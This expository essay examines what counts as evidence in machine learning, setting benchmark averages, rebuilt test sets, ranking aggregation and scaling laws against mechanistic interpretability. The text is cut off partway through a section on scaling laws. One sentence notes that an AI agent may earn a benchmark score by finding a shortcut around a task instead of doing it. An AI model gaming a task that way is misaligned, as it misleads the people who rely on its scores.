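# What counts as adequate evidence in machine learning research: aggregate metrics and mechanistic analysis

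## The dispute and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers disagree about what counts as evidence. Many rely on numbers computed over large collections of cases, such as average test scores or curves relating a model's error to its size. Others rely on closely studying single cases or the computations inside one trained network. Each group tends to find the other's evidence weak, and because they review each other's papers, the disagreement affects which papers get published.

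In an invented but ordinary case, a team has a neural network that labels film reviews positive or negative. The team proposes a method for finding the part of the network that handles negation and so stops "not a good film" from counting as praise. As evidence, it presents six reviews in which switching off the part the method picked out turns a correct label into a wrong one, while switching off other parts changes nothing. One reviewer suspects that these are the six that worked, and asks for average accuracy over a standard set of 10,000 reviews. Another thinks that anyone who looked at the average would miss the finding. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 reviews depend on a negation, and switching off the part makes the network mislabel exactly those. Accuracy falls from, say, 94 per cent to 92, but slight damage spread at random over all the reviews could produce the same fall.

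The suspicion about hand-picked examples is fair, but the average would not settle it. Counting how many of the 200 labels flipped, and how many of the other 9,800 did, would address it much better. Those counts also summarize many cases, so the dispute is only partly about using numbers as evidence. Requests for averages are still common. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains that the field judges empirical work mainly by its effect on a single score, and asks reviewers not to reject a paper mostly because it sets no new record.

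### Training, testing and scores

A neural network is a long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions or more, and training sets their values. A computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (this error is called the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. After many repetitions, the network performs the task, usually by an internal rule that nobody wrote, so people can know that it works without knowing how.

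A model's score depends partly on chance, because training typically starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes this randomness. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with different scores, so a small gap between two models may be due to luck. Larger changes to an experiment affect comparisons more. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often have to revise their conclusions about which algorithm is best when they change or widen the experimental setting.

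Researchers test a network on examples that were not used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same terms. The score is usually an accuracy or some other mean, which is a summary statistic, a single number that stands for many measurements. A score means little without a baseline, a simpler method to compare with. For example, 94 per cent on film reviews is a poor result if counting cheerful words gets 93. A scaling plot shows how a model's average error changes as its size, data or computing power grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to such a plot.

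Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement tracks the property it is named after. If a benchmark of "sentiment understanding" consists mostly of reviews containing words like "superb" and "dreadful", a network can do well by spotting those words. The benchmark's name is then misleading, even though the score is calculated correctly.

### Cases and internal workings

Case-level analysis is the study of individual inputs, outputs or runs instead of averages over them. For an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, this means studying the record of those steps, which is called log analysis.

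Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It starts from activations, the values that the network's internal units take on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a negation. To look for a negation feature, a researcher can record activations on a few thousand reviews, mark which reviews contain a negation, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups using only the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about negation, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher needs an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal part of the network made to see how the output changes.

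A feature need not correspond to a single unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to a researcher's account, carries out one task. The account's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the network does.

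### Anscombe's quartet

The standard demonstration of what a summary statistic can leave out dates from 1973, when the statistician Francis Anscombe made up four small datasets to attack the notion that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". The quotation comes from the article partly reproduced in Cherry's *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets*. Each set has eleven pairs of values, and sets 1 to 3 share their x values.

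| x (sets 1–3) | y, set 1 | y, set 2 | y, set 3 | x, set 4 | y, set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 | 8 | 6.58 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 | 8 | 5.76 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 | 8 | 7.71 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 | 8 | 8.84 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 | 8 | 8.47 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 | 8 | 5.56 |
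| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 | 8 | 7.91 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 | 8 | 6.89 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 | 19 | 12.50 |

In all four sets, the mean of x is 9 and the mean of y is 7.50. The variance, which measures spread around the mean, is 11 for x and about 4.125 for y. The correlation between x and y, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line, is 0.816. The best-fitting line is also the same, y = 3 + 0.5x. Its slope is the sum of the products of the x and y deviations from their means, divided by the sum of the squared x deviations, which is 55/110, or 0.5. Its intercept is 3 because the line must pass through the point (9, 7.50).

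The points look nothing alike when plotted. In set 1 they are scattered loosely around the line. In set 2 they follow a smooth curve that peaks at x = 11 and then falls. In set 3 ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line, roughly y = 4 + 0.35x, and a single outlier at x = 13 makes the fitted line steeper. In set 4 ten points share the value x = 8, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point, at x = 19, and could not be computed without it.

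The difference matters when somebody uses the line to make predictions. At x = 16, it predicts y = 11 for every set. That is a sensible guess for set 1. If the curve in set 2 continues, it gives about 6, and the ten regular points of set 3 give about 9.5. Set 4 offers no basis for a guess.

Anscombe's example warns against trusting a few particular summaries without looking at the data, but it isn't a case against numbers in general. A statistician could tell the four sets apart numerically by refitting the line with each point left out in turn, and Anscombe wanted people to study calculations and graphs together. The problem isn't limited to these 44 points. Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice of Autodesk Research later found a way to give a dataset almost any shape while keeping chosen statistics the same to two decimal places. Scientific American's *What This Graph of a Dinosaur Can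 Teach Us* shows their results, which include a star, a letter X and a tyrannosaur.

### Four claims that evidence may have to support

People who argue about evidence in machine learning often have different claims in mind. Four come up constantly.

1. One model is better than another. Benchmark scores for both models, over several seeds, are the natural evidence, and the inner workings of either hardly matter. The weak point is the word "better", which always means better on some range of tasks that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

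2. A trend will continue. Measurements at many model sizes help, but all of them lie inside the range that researchers have already covered and the claim concerns what lies outside it. The line through Anscombe's second set fails at x = 16 for this reason.

3. A behaviour has a certain cause. The evidence has to separate the proposed cause from its rivals. Sometimes more data of the same kind cannot do that, however much of it there is. Identifiability is the question of whether the available data could single out one explanation at all.

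4. A research method works. One good discovery is weak support, because the claim covers future uses as well. Researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, or else a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a goal they cannot test directly.

The team with the film reviews made a causal claim, that a particular part of the network handles negation, and a claim about its method, that it finds such parts. The six interventions give some evidence for the causal claim but almost none for the claim about the method, which the team tried on only one network and one phenomenon. The sceptical reviewer wanted overall accuracy, which is mainly useful here for comparing models, and nobody in the story was doing that.

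Even a comparison needs more than the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of benchmarks, expresses this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measured score, M(F), supports an inference, I, only together with a set of assumptions, A. Most arguments about benchmarks are about A. In *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman lists seven grounds on which people choose methods, from mathematical theory and benchmark gains to success in the marketplace, and says that none is enough alone. That seems right for the general question of which method to use, but one kind of evidence can provide most of the support for a narrower claim.

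### From the alchemy speech to language models

In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe objected that artificial intelligence researchers described their systems but rarely published evaluations of their performance, as Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) recall in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. By 2017, the objection was the opposite, that researchers published little besides performance evaluations.

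In December of that year, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for earlier work with Benjamin Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi told the audience, as Synced (2017) reported. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, worse, wrong. LeCun argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years over their lack of a convergence guarantee, although the networks worked well in practice.

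LeCun had heard a demand for theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied making one, agreed that alchemical approaches are useful, and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let newcomers understand what the experts knew. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, complained more bluntly that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work, and said they wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different things. LeCun's history is a good argument for using a method before anyone can explain it, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular explanation is true.

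Batch normalization, one of the speech's examples, shows the gap. It is a step in a network that rescales activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one over a small batch of examples. It speeds up training, and by 2018 most deep networks used it. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the constant change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it followed by random noise whose distribution changed at every step. The noise made the layer inputs less stable than in the network without batch normalization, but the noisy version still trained far better than that network and nearly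 as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization.

The performance gain was never in doubt, and Rahimi and Recht had meant to praise it. A fairly small experiment provided evidence about the explanation for the gain, which years of good scores had not. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters move, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and with proofs under stated conditions. Other ways of normalizing activations had a similar effect on both smoothness and training, which fits their account and also means that batch normalization is not unique.

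Batch normalization is also the first example in Lipton and Steinhardt's 2018 essay, whose main complaint is that papers present speculation as explanation. They point out that the original paper never specified how to measure the shift it blamed, and that later authors repeated the explanation as well known. They find the same fault in their own work. A related complaint is that papers credit gains to the wrong cause. A series of improvements in language modelling, which the papers had credited to new network designs, came from better tuning of the training settings. When the designs were tuned with equal care, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. The usual safeguard is an ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of a method one at a time to see which matter. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that this is not always worth the delay. The 2012 paper that made neural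 networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some proved unnecessary, but the results were so strong that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile.

Six years later, in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons themselves. They argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory, meaning that they look for patterns and hypotheses, but are presented as confirmatory, meaning that they test a hypothesis fixed in advance. Researchers proposing a new method try variants until one does well, then report a benchmark table as though it were a test, and adding a significance calculation at the end cannot fix this. The paper cites a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank,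 depending on the choice of datasets, metric and way of averaging. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues want more replications, more comparisons by people who have no method of their own among those compared, and journals and conferences that accept exploratory work as a contribution when its aim is understanding. By this standard, the six film reviews are respectable exploratory evidence, and many benchmark tables are also only exploratory.

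The argument has since spread to language models and interpretability. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe evaluation as "at a crisis point", partly because the possible inputs and outputs are almost unlimited and many tasks have no well-defined right answer. In interpretability, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have written an essay defending qualitative research on the insides of networks, which now stands alongside Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks.

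## Benchmark averages and model rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, begins his defence of benchmarks in an essay for the institute by accepting the criticisms of them. He agrees that benchmarks narrow what researchers work on, encourage gaming, carry social biases and misrepresent what models can do, especially compared with people. These faults make it hard to explain how the field has made real advances mainly by competing on benchmarks.

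Benchmarking lets researchers do anything with the training data, with or without a reason to expect it to work, and then ranks the resulting models by their performance on the test data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page about the work of Hardt's group, describes the benchmark as the only mechanism that moderates what the field does. Researchers don't have to agree on why an idea should work, which suits a field with little theory. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, adopted the scheme in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recounts that the agency had heard grand promises since the 1960s and needed a way to find out whether anyone was making progress.

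"Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," Hardt writes. By the standards of statistics, they should have failed. A test score is a fair estimate of future performance only if nobody used the test data to build the model. When thousands of teams try variants and keep whichever scores best, they partly select for luck on those particular questions. Statisticians therefore advise keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

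*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) argues that the primary scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the absolute scores people have focused on. Absolute scores change whenever the data change, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. A stable order is the evidence needed to support a claim that one model is better than another.

### Rebuilt test sets

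The order might be stable only because everyone keeps using the same test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making new tests for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, which gave them 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran about a decade's worth of existing models on the new images. The table shows some of the results, with accuracies in per cent.

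| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
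| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drops were equivalent to about five years of progress, but the models' rankings barely changed on either benchmark.

Chance cannot explain drops of that size, since it shifts accuracy by at most about one point either way on a test of 10,000 images. The later models also lost the least. If years of adaptation to the old test had caused the drops, these models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy is approximately 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it is 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A slope above one means that each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more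 than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test.

The argument from the slope is weaker than it looks for CIFAR-10, because the best models were already close to 100 per cent accuracy and their scores could not differ much. The top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while that of the old random-features method almost doubled. But Hardt's case rests on the order of the models, which is the same whether one measures accuracy or error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* found errors in about 6 per cent of ImageNet's validation labels, and correcting or removing them also left the models' relative rankings unchanged.

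### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues had tried to copy the original data, but Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried to build a dataset as different from it as possible. Their dataset has 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, like ImageNet, but differs in nearly everything else. The classes are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet does not use, and no person checked the labels. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web. Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model not trained on ImageNet to select images whose captions were similar to the dictionary definition of each class.

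Salaudeen and Hardt then trained landmark designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on the new data. This is a harder test than running already trained models on new images, because it can show whether the designs themselves are better or only better suited to ImageNet. The researchers knew the ImageNet ranking and could have tuned each network until it took the same rank on the new data. To prevent this, they decided in advance which few settings to tune and gave every network the same number of training runs.

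The models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, but the best network reached only about 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNot, compared with about 85 per cent on ImageNet. A straight line with a slope of 0.46 predicts the ImageNot accuracies from the ImageNet ones with an adjusted R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. If the field had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, despite its noise, it would probably have picked the same winners.

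That conclusion applies to large differences between models. The comparison included only a handful of designs, most of them far apart in performance, and limited tuning may have kept some from doing their best. When Salaudeen and Hardt also trained the networks on CIFAR-10, the top two, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, switched places, though the difference between them was within the margin of error. The first and fourth models on the original ImageNet test also changed order in Recht and colleagues' experiment. The smallest difference that can reliably rank two models depends on the number of test examples.

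### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is p. Squaring doesn't change 0 or 1, so the mean of the squared score is also p. Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so the score for a single answer has variance p − p², or p(1 − p).

Variances of independent answers add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root:

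SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here about 2.5 points, so a score of 80 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent.

If two models score 80 and 81 per cent, each on its own sample of n questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances, (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.19)/n, or 0.3139/n. For the one-point gap to be statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than 0.01, so n must be at least 1.96² × 0.3139 / 0.01², or about 12,000 questions for each model.

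If both models answer the same questions instead, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. When these make up 10 per cent of the test, a one-point gap means that the better model alone is right on 5.5 per cent of all questions and the other alone on 4.5 per cent. Scoring these two groups +1 and −1, and all other questions 0, gives a mean of 0.01 and a mean square of 0.10, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.01², or 0.0999. The number of questions needed falls to 1.96² × 0.0999 / 0.01², or about 3,800. It falls because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 31 per cent of the questions, and giving both models the same questions would not reduce the number needed.

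Both formulas divide by the square of the gap, and their numerators barely change, so a gap half as large requires about four times as many questions.

| Accuracies compared | Separate samples | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 440 | 150 |
| 80% and 82% | 3,000 | 960 |
| 80% and 81% | 12,100 | 3,800 |
| 80% and 80.5% | 48,700 | 15,400 |
| 80% and 80.1% | 1,227,000 | 384,000 |

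These are minimum figures. A researcher with 3,800 shared questions would miss a true one-point gap about half the time, because the measured gap will fall below one point that often. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes about 7,800 questions.

MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. If two models disagree on 10 per cent of them, their scores must differ by at least about half a point for the gap to be significant at the 95 per cent level. Leads of a few tenths of a point, on this or any smaller test, are mostly noise. This calculation treats the two models as fixed, so a claim that one training method beats another also needs several random seeds, which extra questions can't replace.

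### Unknown training data

ImageNet competitors all trained on the same images, but language model developers choose their own huge collections of text, from the web and elsewhere, and often do not disclose them. Two models may therefore differ greatly in how well their training prepared them for a test. One worry is that the training text included the test questions. A subtler one is that a developer may include a lot of material that resembles the test, such as practice questions in the same format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this second practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and measures how much it affects evaluation results.

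Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a formula in which accuracy starts at the level of guessing and rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They added a term for models trained after November 2023, when technical reports had begun to mention training on material similar to benchmark tasks. At equal computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, or trained it a little further, on the same task material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models' ranks on GSM8K changed by 7.7 places on average, and one model moved by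 21.

Leaked questions could also have produced the newer models' original advantage, so the researchers looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests usually check which answer the model rates most probable as a continuation of the question, and in that format the newer models had no lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led. Making the reverse change to MMLU removed their lead there. The newer models had become better at multiple choice, but there was little sign that they knew more.

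Heavy fine-tuning could remove real differences between models along with those that come only from preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly addressed this concern by giving some of the older models extra preparation, which recreated a gap like the original one, and then fine-tuning all of them, which removed it. The adjustment therefore removes advantages that come from preparation. Models trained with more computing power still did better afterwards, so some differences survive it. It is less clear whether the adjustment also hides smaller real advantages.

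### Many tasks in one ranking

Language models can be given almost any task, so evaluators test them on dozens and combine the results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others, including the widely used HELM, use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins.

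Win rates can behave oddly. Suppose models A and B compete on five tasks, and A leads because it is better on three of them. Then someone adds a weak model, C.

| Tasks | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

Each model now has ten comparisons. A beats B three times and C three times, for a win rate of 60 per cent. B beats A twice and C five times, for 70 per cent. Adding C therefore moves B into first place, even though C is not the best model on any task and neither A nor B has changed. Zhang and Hardt's own example has nine tasks, and the added model breaks a tie for first place.

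The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule of this type has some defect, so a different rule would not solve the problem. For a benchmark with at least three tasks and three models, any rule that ranks the models using only their order on each task has at least one of these defects: one task determines the whole ranking, a model that beats another on every task can fail to rank above it, or the order of two models can depend on the results of a third.

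Averaging the scores avoids the problem of the third model but makes the ranking depend on how widely the scores on each task are spread. Suppose someone replaces half the answer key of one task with random answers. The models should keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink by half, so the task counts half as much in the average. Zhang and Hardt had a program search for the most disruptive noise of this kind. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tasks, such noise could move a model by 86 per cent of the length of the list, or by 45 per cent when at least half of each answer key had to stay intact. These are worst cases, and ordinary noise would do much less. The comparison between benchmarks is more informative. Rankings were more fragile the more the tasks disagreed, and ImageNet, which they divided at random into 20 "tasks", was among the most stable. This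 is to be expected, because if all the tasks put the models in the same order, no weighting can change it.

According to *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), choosing which test datasets to train a model on so that it comes first is the same mathematical problem as bribing voters to rank a candidate higher.

Even a stable, honestly reported aggregate can hide what people want to know. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) studied TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models on 51 datasets laid out like spreadsheets. Its main measure is Elo, a chess rating based on wins and losses. They added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, and it ranked first by Elo because it never did badly. Another imaginary model came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures.

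The pattern occurs with real models too. RealMLP led TabArena when the benchmark came out, but in Tschalzev and colleagues' analysis it matched the best performance on only two datasets, each time alongside other models. Nine of the 27 models were "irreplaceable", meaning that on at least one dataset they beat every other model by a statistically significant margin. Some of those, such as CatBoost, fail on many other datasets and have mediocre averages. Tschalzev and colleagues accept that the aggregate is the right guide for someone who wants one dependable default. The individual results are more useful to someone with a particular dataset or a researcher looking for new ideas. Irreplaceability also depends on which models are compared, since adding a near-copy of a model would make the original replaceable.

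### From a score to a conclusion

Both difficulties concern the assumptions that link a score to a conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes a procedure, borrowed from educational testing, for checking those assumptions. Researchers state exactly what they want to infer, list the conditions under which the inference would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

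A model's error rate on ImageNet can be taken as its error rate at classifying images in general only if the inference has internal, external and content validity. Internal validity means that the score correctly estimates performance on further images of the same kind, which years of reusing the test put in some doubt. External validity means that the result carries over to other datasets, and the rebuilt test and ImageNot show that error rates do not. Content validity means that the benchmark properly represents the task, and here ImageNet's problems are more basic. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. About a fifth of the images could reasonably have more than one label, but each has only one. The official competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, so a model would get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it guessed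 "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan".

The inference about error rates therefore fails, but we can still make the weaker inference that a model which ranks higher on ImageNet tends to be better at classifying images. Hardt reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The MMLU experiment follows the same pattern. Newer models did score higher, but concluding that they knew more required content validity, and the change of format showed that it was missing.

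Different conclusions from benchmark results require different supporting evidence. GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, outperformed the leading operational system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. A forecasting service would need more evidence before using it to issue storm warnings, because the standard measures often penalize errors on rare, severe events too lightly, and GraphCast's longer-range forecasts tend to be blurry. In the Fragile Families Challenge, where teams tried to predict events in young people's lives, every model did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that, they would have to rule out the possibility that the models did poorly because the sample was too small or because relevant predictors weren't measured.

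The procedure cannot determine which other datasets are relevant. That remains a matter of judgement, because "image classification" has no sharp boundary. But the procedure does show people who disagree about a benchmark which assumption they disagree about.

### Hardt's replies

Hardt agrees that language models have broken the old approach to benchmarking, and says the field had got away with neglecting its methodology mostly by luck. When training data is unknown, the proposed remedy is to give every model the same preparation before comparing them, rather than trying to police how each was prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

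In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared rankings of 61 models across 24 benchmarks. Rankings from different benchmarks often contradict each other when evaluators test models as released, but they agreed much better after every model received the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Within a family of related models, the rankings agreed nearly perfectly. The paper also reports that essentially one underlying factor accounts for the scores across all models and benchmarks.

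*Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, a benchmark that fine-tunes every model before testing it has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

Equal preparation takes computing time and needs suitable practice material, which may be expensive or not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that works without such material. It made the conflicting rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, agree much more closely. The larger limitation is that equal preparation measures what a model could do after adaptation, while many people want to know what it does as released. Zhang and colleagues concede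 that direct evaluation is still useful for that.

Hardt offers no solution to the voting problem and does not expect a perfect one. Equal preparation should still reduce the problem. Rankings are fragile when tasks disagree, so the choice of voting rule matters less if fine-tuning removes much of the disagreement. But if a single factor explains the scores, the other 23 benchmarks may add little.

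Hardt is more worried about a third problem, which is that evaluators are running out of ways to grade answers as models become more capable than their human graders. Using models as judges is cheap, but they are biased towards their own output. Statisticians can correct for that bias with a small number of reliable human labels. But when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. By the standard error formula, doubling the labels narrows the margin of error by only about 30 per cent.

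### What an average can support

A benchmark average is good evidence that one model is better than another if the gap is larger than the sampling error, the models were prepared similarly, and the tasks resemble the intended use. It is much weaker evidence that a model has a particular accuracy, since its score may fall by ten points on a new set of similar questions.

Averages over several seeds and datasets are strong evidence that a method works when the method is meant to produce better models. ImageNot provides this kind of evidence for the model designs of the 2010s. Averages are weaker evidence for methods meant to explain networks, because there is no benchmark for understanding.

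Benchmark averages are weak evidence that a trend will continue. Even the trend in past scores can be misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that recent models' apparent progress at a given level of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size once all the models had equal preparation.

An average on its own cannot show why a model behaves as it does. An AI agent, for example, may earn the same score by doing a task or by finding a shortcut around it. But an average can measure the outcome of an experiment about causes. The best evidence that preparation explained the newer models' lead consists entirely of average accuracies from before and after researchers changed how much preparation the models had.

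## Scaling plots and other regularities in aggregate measurements

Researchers use scaling plots to predict how a larger model would perform, which they can't do from a single benchmark average. They train a series of models of increasing size with the same recipe, record each model's average loss on text it has not seen, and plot the losses against size on logarithmic axes. The points usually lie close to a smooth curve. Researchers fit a formula to this curve and extend it to predict the loss of a model that would be too expensive to train just for the measurement.

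### Fitting a scaling law

A widely used formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss. A language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers fit the five constants to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the measured ones.

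In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind modeled loss as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term (A/N^a) is 0.354 and the data term (B/D^b) is 0.536, so the predicted loss is 2.58. Doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, which reduces it to 0.280 but lowers the total loss only to 2.51. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

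Developers use the formula to decide how large a model to train. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model has to make do with less data. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and cuts the data by 1 per cent. The size term shrinks by about a per cent of its value (0.34 per cent here), and the data term grows by about b per cent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel:

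a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best model size is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and model and data should grow at the same rate.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated this exponent at about 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Models of the time followed this pattern. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

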